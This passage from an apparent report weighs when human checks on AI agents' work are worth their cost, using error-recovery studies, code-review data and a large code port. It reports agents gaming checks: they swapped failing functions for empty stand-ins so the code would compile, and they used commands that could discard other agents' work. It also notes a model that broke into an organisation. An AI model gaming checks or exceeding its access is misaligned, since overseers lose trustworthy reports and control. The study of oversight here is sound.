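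Neither collection records how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, or whether anyone could undo it, so we can't use them to measure how harm varies with delay. They can also miss incidents that nobody has found yet. Wang, Zhu and colleagues copied the records on 17 June 2026, the day before the Medicare breach. By then, at least one of Anthropic's models had broken into a real organisation, but Anthropic did not disclose it for another six weeks.

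## When an earlier human check is worth its price

A company that uses agents has to decide when a person should check their work, even without a good estimate of how much it loses by finding errors late.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a person will inspect the finished work anyway, and the company is considering an extra check partway through. On average, the extra check pays for itself if

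$$q \times r \times (L - E) > C + F$$

Here *q* is the chance that the run already contains an error the agent won't fix on its own, *r* is the chance that the check catches it, and *L* and *E* are the costs of fixing it late and early. *C* is the cost of the check. *F* is the average cost per run of false alarms, in which the reviewer interrupts an agent that was doing fine or would have fixed its own error.

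Suppose, using invented figures, that reading the half-finished work takes ten minutes and one check in ten raises a false alarm that wastes 20 minutes. Checking and false alarms then take an average of 12 minutes per run. If the check catches half of the errors, and catching one early saves 120 minutes, the check is worthwhile only if more than one run in five contains an error (*q* above 0.2). If *q* is only 0.1, catching an error early has to save more than 240 minutes.

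Catching an error early often saves only a little time. In the invented sales analysis, noticing the wrong column early saved 25 minutes of human time. A 12-minute check that caught every such error would need to find one in almost half of all runs to be worthwhile, unless the agent's own steps were expensive.

An earlier check saves more work per error but finds fewer errors, because the agent hasn't made the later ones yet. Suppose a 100-step run contains one error, equally likely to be at any step, and the reviewer always catches it if it has already happened. A check at step 10 has a 10% chance of catching the error and would then save 90 steps, so it saves 9 steps on average. A check at step 50 has a 50% chance of catching it and would then save 50 steps, for an average of 25, the most a single check can save here. But if everything depends on one early decision, such as which customers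 count as active, the best time to check is right after that decision.

A check on an outside effect has to come before the action. In the earlier example of a customer file sent to the wrong company, a check before the agent sends the file could save the whole $50,000. If the check takes 12 minutes of staff time, costs $12, and catches half of these mistakes, it pays for itself when the agent would make the mistake more than about once in 2,000 times.

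### How often agents repair their own errors

The value of *q* depends on what agents do when nobody steps in. Duan, Jia and colleagues measured this in 1,259 recorded runs (*When to Intervene?*, 2026). In 986 of them, computer-use agents worked in browsers, spreadsheets and other desktop programs. In the other 273, an agent based on GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label.

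An error counted as recovered once its effect on the task was gone, whether or not the agent showed signs of noticing it. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognized the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's website and resumed the search.

| Model | Runs | Errors | Errors recovered from | Unrecovered errors per run |
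|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 61% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (websites) | 273 | 201 | 33% | 0.49 |

The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, though the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. When an agent visibly recognized its error, it typically did so after about one step.

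These rates look much better than those in *CUA-Recovery*, where no agent completed more than about a quarter of the tasks it took over. That experiment included only errors that an agent had already failed to undo. Duan and colleagues counted every error they could identify, including slips that the agent fixed at once, so their figures are a better guide to *q*.

The last column of the table still isn't *q*. Some runs had several unrecovered errors, so the share of runs with at least one must be lower than the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may be lower for the others. Some of the errors were also harmless, since agents completed the task in 21% of the runs where they recovered from none of their errors. But they failed in 40% of the runs where they recovered from all of them, so either something went wrong that the labels don't capture or the task was too hard.

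Agents often fix their own errors quickly, which is an argument for waiting briefly before interrupting. On the desktop tasks, agents eventually fixed 55% of their errors, so a person who stepped in at every error would have interrupted unnecessarily more than half the time. At least half of these fixes came within two steps. A person who waited two steps would therefore have had about a quarter fewer errors to deal with, and around 62% of the remaining ones would have needed help. Waiting two steps adds at most two dependent steps to the rework, but it could do serious harm if one of those steps sends a payment or deletes a file.

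Interrupting might also stop an agent from learning. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 48% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reused what they had learned. But we would expect a higher rate even if the agents learned nothing, because an agent that has just fixed an error has shown that it can fix that type. An agent that kept making and fixing the same easy mistake would also raise the 76% figure by adding many successful recoveries.

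Duan and colleagues built a program, ReCoF, to predict whether an agent would fix a given error, using only the task and up to five steps ending at the error. They tested it on 238 errors from tasks it had not seen. Depending on the model, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent would not fix, and about 70% of its warnings were right. The researchers did not try any interventions, so their runs don't show how much an agent gains from early help or loses by waiting for it.

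That could prevent many unnecessary interruptions, but the researchers told ReCoF where the error was, and a real monitor would have to find it first. The monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested on partial coding runs caught at most 29% of the runs that were past recovery. With *r* at 0.29 instead of 0.5, the check in the invented example would need *q* to be above 0.34. None of these studies measured how often a person looking at a half-finished run would do better.

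### Human time during and after a run

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to human checks when agents produce much more work. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they become part of the code. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

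Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times. The company closed the gap partly by having each person review about twice as many pull requests, but mostly by moving review to AI tools. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, and approvals without comment held steady at around half.

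The available measures of quality did not get worse. Developers were no more likely to revert a change after it was merged. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was about as likely to submit a bug fix as a new feature. The lost human reviews may have been catching few serious errors, in which case dropping them was sensible. Or the errors may take longer than two weeks to appear. He et al. say only that quality did not drop suddenly, and note that their measures miss many defects.

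AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing.

Overload affects both sides of the break-even condition. A reviewer with twice as many changes to read may approve more of them without a close look, which lowers *r*. The other side rises above the minutes a check takes, because the reviewer can't spend those minutes on other changes. Adding a check to every run could therefore catch fewer errors in total than adding one only to the riskiest runs.

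One company may not be typical, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a weaker pattern in public code from 224 organizations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with a trace of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term apparently for people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

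People also step in before a run ends. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successful research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier produced this figure. It isn't an estimate of *q*, because an intervention might correct an error, supply missing information or change the request. It also covers only successes, and if people intervened just as often in failures, we would have no evidence that the interventions helped.

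OpenAI did not report how long interventions took, but its data show why their length matters. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, or about 25 hours of agent work per person per day. A 12-minute check for every hour of agent work would take about five hours of each person's day. The same check for every four hours would take about 75 minutes.

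### Research that its reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe a case where people saw the result only at the end. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who had written the originals then graded the agent's papers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

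Both agents had settled on a weak approach early. One planned to explore different methods for 42 hours but stopped after five hours. The other rejected all six of its ideas within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests, and spent most of the remaining 110 hours building a paper around the claim that no solution existed. Neither started again, although each could have. AI reviewers criticized many of the faults the experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

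An expert who looked at either project on the second day could have seen the problem. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether pointing it out would have rescued the paper, and they doubt that more time alone would have helped. But the expert could also have stopped the project. Kirgis and colleagues say grading this kind of work in depth takes days. If it takes 16 hours, a one-hour check that stops one hopeless project in every ten saves an average of 1.6 hours of grading per project checked, as long as it rarely stops a good one.

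Two papers are a very small sample, and the experts knew that an AI had written what they were grading. A manager could probably reject a bad report faster than an expert can grade a research paper. The agents also caught some errors without human help. A subordinate agent made up or misrepresented a result five times, and the lead agent caught it each time.

None of these studies measures how long it takes to repair agent-written work or compares the same error found after different delays. Anyone using the break-even condition therefore has to estimate the saving from early discovery, even though it affects the answer as much as *q* does.

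### Tests that take over from human checks

Automatic tests can make many human checks unnecessary. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate more than 535,000 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun, and Anthropic owns it and employs him.

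No person could have read more than a million new lines closely in that time. Instead, each piece of code went through several automatic checks:

- Two other AI agents reviewed every change. They saw only the change itself and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
- The Rust compiler rejected code that broke the language's rules. At one point it listed about 16,000 errors, which became the agents' list of things to fix.
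- Bun's existing tests, with about a million individual checks, compared the program's behaviour with what it should do. They were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version as well as the old one.

The reviewing agents caught some errors that the compiler could not. In one case, the new code compiled but freed memory that another part of the program was still using. In the first full test run, 972 test files then failed. Two days later, 23 still failed, and eventually the tests passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

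Sumner spent his own time where an error would have affected the most later steps. He worked out translation rules with Claude for about three hours and read through the resulting guide. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, because a bad rule could have put the same mistake into hundreds of files.

The trial covered three files, too few to reveal every problem. About two minutes into the full run, agents working side by side began using commands that could hide or discard one another's unfinished work. Later, to make the code compile, the agents replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepts an empty function, so this would have looked like progress if compiling were the only test. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

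Sumner still watched the agents for most of the 11 days. He read their output for signs of trouble and changed their instructions rather than correcting the code by hand. This let him supervise far more work than he could have read line by line.

The Rust version of Bun seems to be in everyday use. The software developer Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a version of Bun that the project had not yet officially released. This supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June and that hardly anyone noticed. But users can overlook bugs, so this is only weak evidence about how many remained.

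Good tests reduce the value of a human check by leaving fewer errors for it to find. In the invented example, if tests caught 90% of the agent's errors and the agent fixed them, *q* would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. A 12-minute human check would then be worthwhile only if each error it caught saved more than 20 hours.

The port was unusually easy to test, because the old program already defined the right behaviour. In the research projects, no automatic test could show the agents whether they had chosen an interesting method or given up on an idea too soon. A company can still test parts of a market analysis automatically, for example by comparing the totals with its accounts.

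### Whether better agents need fewer checks

Better agents make fewer errors and fix more of them, which lowers *q*. On mostly the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many unrecovered errors per run as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a company keeps giving its agents the same work, a check that was barely worthwhile with one model may no longer be worth doing with the next.

But people tend to give better agents longer tasks. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work, and that agents need more human steering as tasks get more complex. The table shows how this could affect the invented example, where the check takes 12 minutes and catches half of the errors.

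| Agent and run | *q* | Saved per error caught | Average saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent and run | 0.2 | 120 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Half the error rate per step, same run | 0.1 | 120 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Half the error rate per step, twice as many steps in separate subtasks | about 0.2 | 120 minutes | about 12 minutes |
| Half the error rate per step, twice as many steps in a single chain | about 0.2 | 240 minutes | about 24 minutes |

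If the error rate halves and the run stays the same length, the check becomes a waste of time, but if the agent also takes on a chain twice as long, the check becomes twice as valuable as it was before. The check's value stays constant only if the error rate falls to a quarter each time the chain's length doubles. This agrees with the earlier result that an agent with a quarter of the error rate can work about twice as long between tests.

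Reading a longer run may also take longer. If it takes 20 minutes instead of ten, checking and false alarms together take 22 minutes per run. The check of the long chain would then save barely more time than it takes, and the check of the separate subtasks would take more time than it saves. A reviewer can save some of this time by reading only the decisions that later steps depend on, if the agent records them clearly.

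Another argument for fewer checks is that when errors are rare, most alarms are false. In the original example, 100 checks raise ten false alarms and catch ten real errors. If *q* falls to 0.02, they still raise ten false alarms but catch only one real error. A reviewer whose alarms are false ten times out of eleven may reasonably start checking less carefully.

But the errors that remain may be harder to spot, which lowers *r* without making them less expensive. Better agents may also get access to more valuable systems. A company that trusts an agent to draft payments may soon let it send them, and the potential loss then depends little on how many steps the agent would have to redo. The case for dropping routine checks is therefore strongest for contained work with good tests. It is much weaker for approvals before payments, deletions and disclosures, where even a very reliable agent may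 make enough mistakes to justify a 12-minute human check.

A company can estimate *q* by taking a random sample of finished runs and examining them much more thoroughly than usual. If it finds costly errors in 10 runs out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 5% and 18%, which is below the 20% needed in the original example. The company would have to repeat the sampling after switching to a new model or assigning longer tasks, since either could change the rate.
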